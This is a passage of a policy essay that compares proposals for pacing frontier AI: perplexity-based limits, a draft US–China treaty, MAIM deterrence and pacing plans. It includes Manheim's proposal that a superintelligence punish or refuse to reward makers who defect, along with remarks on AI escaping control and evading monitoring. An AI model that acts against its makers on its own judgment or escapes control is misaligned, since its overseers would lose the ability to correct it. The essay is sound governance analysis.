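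To measure how far AI had advanced, Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity, which Pachocki had recommended about a week earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model does this, and lower is better. If a model always gave the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

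Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures too, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for doing tasks well, and the model learns much of its skill at programming and science.

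*Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary by oaoage on a Japanese news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on an index of overall ability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, about 0.876, and scored 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

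Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the loss figure by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves. That might be tolerable between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would be a serious weakness in an agreement with China, because each side would have to trust the other's figure.

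The treaty's measure counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, so it would not overlook the extra training that made o3 better than GPT-4o, but it doesn't account for how efficiently a developer uses those operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better guide than computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. A perplexity limit would automatically cover some of these efficiency gains, whereas the treaty has to restrict research to address them.

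Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to what MAIM's supporters worry about, but METR and Anthropic's own researchers had struggled to measure it that autumn.

### Manheim's punishment for defectors

Companies or states might agree on limits and then break them, since whoever did so alone could gain a great deal. To discourage this, *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who defects should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence that the defector built would carry out the punishment.

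Manheim reasons that a superintelligence that shared human values would understand treachery. If people had widely endorsed the agreement beforehand, the AI would probably learn of it from its training data, and could punish its makers or refuse to reward them. If it did not share human values, building it would be even more foolish. The agreement would not require an inspectorate or threats against data centres.

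The earlier example of a builder who values winning at 100 and holding back at 20 shows why the punishment has to exceed the gain. If the AI just took away the winnings, the builder would hold back only if it thought that was at least 80% likely to happen. If the AI also imposed a loss of 150, a 32% chance would be enough.

Probably few governments would put the chance even that high. A state bidding for dominance would try to build a system that obeyed it and ignored everyone else's agreements. Manheim thinks such a system would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its makers, but a general might want exactly that obedience. The punishment also comes after someone has built the superintelligence, which is too late if the system has escaped control. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives a little, which seems about right.

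### Five lists side by side

The table compares these proposals with the older ones. "RAND alternatives" means the two plans that treat attacks on AI projects as the main danger.

| | Pivotal act | MAIM | RAND alternatives | Draft treaty | Pacing plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Anyone else building an unaligned AGI | A bid for dominance, especially a recursion by one state | Attacking a rival's AI projects | Building superintelligence or working towards it | Building more capable AI without enough safeguards |
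| Where the line falls | Before a second project becomes dangerous | Near full automation of AI research | At the attack itself | At 10²⁴ training operations and at restricted research | At successive levels of ability; for Amodei, also before full recursive self-improvement |
| Who is bound | Everyone except the project that acts | Any state able to make such a bid | The United States and China | Members, and outsiders under pressure | AI companies |
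| Who enforces | The project that acts | Rival states | Each state, through its own defences and retaliation | Member states, led by the United States and China | The government in Amodei's plan, the companies in OpenAI's |
| Is terrorism covered? | Only if it involves an unaligned AGI | No, left to nonproliferation | Partly, through better defences | Partly, but existing open models stay in use | Partly, through tests and safeguards |
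| Is loss of control covered? | Yes | Mainly in a state's recursion | Preparation only, with no means of stopping a project | Yes, by halting development | Yes, by slowing development |
| When it ends | Once nobody else can build an unaligned AGI | When rivals can agree on a supervised recursion | No set end | When researchers can show that superintelligence would be safe | No set end; each limit lifts as safeguards improve |

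Only the RAND plans leave AI development alone. The others all restrain someone from building more powerful AI, but for different reasons. The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building it before researchers know how to control it. MAIM is mainly meant to stop one state from building it alone, and the pacing plans are meant to stop anyone from building it unsafely. The pivotal act is also meant to prevent unsafe development, but a project that trusts only itself to be safe ends up stopping everyone else.

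Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the United States and China will eventually start something like a slow recursion together under joint supervision. The treaty would forbid this until alignment research had matured. OpenAI's limits would allow it if the safeguards were good enough, while Amodei's speed limits would at least slow it down. If an American company by itself trained a well-tested model with ten times the computing power the treaty permits, it would break the treaty, but neither the pacing plans nor MAIM would necessarily prevent it.

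The pacing plans offer little to a government that fears domination by a rival. An American company could meet every safety requirement and still give the United States a strategic monopoly. China might fear a superintelligence that reliably followed orders more than one that didn't, because the United States could use it. The treaty addresses both domination and loss of control, but it would require both countries to give up what they most want from AI.

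How much an agreement would protect against terrorism depends largely on when it starts. The draft treaty would keep terrorists from getting better models than those already available, but Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are public. By December 2026 these included Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Restoring the hacking skills that Moonshot had tried to leave out might well take fewer than 10²² operations, and the treaty would not require permission for that.

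None of the five does much about erosion of control, because companies and armies could keep handing decisions to existing AI systems even if nobody trained another one.

### Can threats enforce a treaty?

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to agreements, and there is a good case that deterrence and agreements need each other. A threat works better when both sides know exactly what will trigger it, and a treaty needs consequences for those who break it.

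The earlier example of a sabotage threat shows how a treaty could help. The rival had an 80% chance of noticing the project, an 80% chance of then deciding to attack, and an 80% chance of succeeding if it did. The overall chance of successful sabotage was therefore about 51%, but the builder would hold back only if it was about 73%. Suppose inspections raise the chance of noticing to 95%, and putting the chips in a few known places raises the chance of success to 95%. The overall chance becomes 72%. To reach 73%, the chance of the rival deciding to attack would have to rise only from 80% to 81%. An agreed line might achieve that by removing the argument over whether the builder had done anything wrong.

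A treaty would also slow down a frightened government. Under the draft, a state accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask for an inspection. An inspection is the sort of second check that, in the false-alarm example, raised the share of flagged projects that were real recursions from 27% to 87%.

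The draft treaty depends just as much on the threat, because its Executive Council decides by consensus and its first members are the United States and China. The Council must approve each challenge inspection and decide whether a member has broken the treaty, so as drafted, either country could veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and their draft has both countries run their own verification alongside the coalition's. If one cheated, the other would have to decide for itself whether to act, which is close to MAIM but with far better evidence.

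The combination looks stronger against other countries. In 1963 General LeMay thought the United States would have a much better chance of coercing China with Soviet help, which it never got. A country that started a project the treaty forbids would face the United States and China together, and it would struggle even to buy the chips. Russia could still threaten nuclear retaliation, but few other countries could.

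The two tools can also interfere with each other. A register of every large chip cluster shows inspectors where to look, but it is also a list of targets. A country planning to break the treaty could first disable its rival's declared chips and then race ahead alone. Each side would therefore be tempted to hide some chips as insurance, and if the other side found them, they would look just like preparations to cheat.

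Some violations would also be easy to detect but too minor to justify a war. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would plainly break the treaty, but it would use less compute than DeepSeek-V3 did, and no sensible leader would risk a war with a nuclear power to stop it. A recursion might justify that risk but is much harder to detect. Sanctions could be used against smaller violations for a while, but a government that broke the limits a little at a time could still get a long way before its rivals thought sabotage was justified. Abecassis saw this kind of salami slicing as a problem for MAIM.

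Threats and agreements may also conflict in timing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to come first and lead to inspections. Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building and transparency and work up to the full treaty. Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects at all. This contradicts the treaty's article on protective actions unless the promise makes an exception for violations.

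Events in 2026 offer a little support for starting with openness. Amodei notes that the White House had set up an incident reporting hotline with China, and that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Neither step required anyone to threaten a data centre. But a hotline is a small concession. Telling a rival where nearly all of a country's AI chips are would be a far greater one, and governments might make it only if they feared what would happen otherwise.
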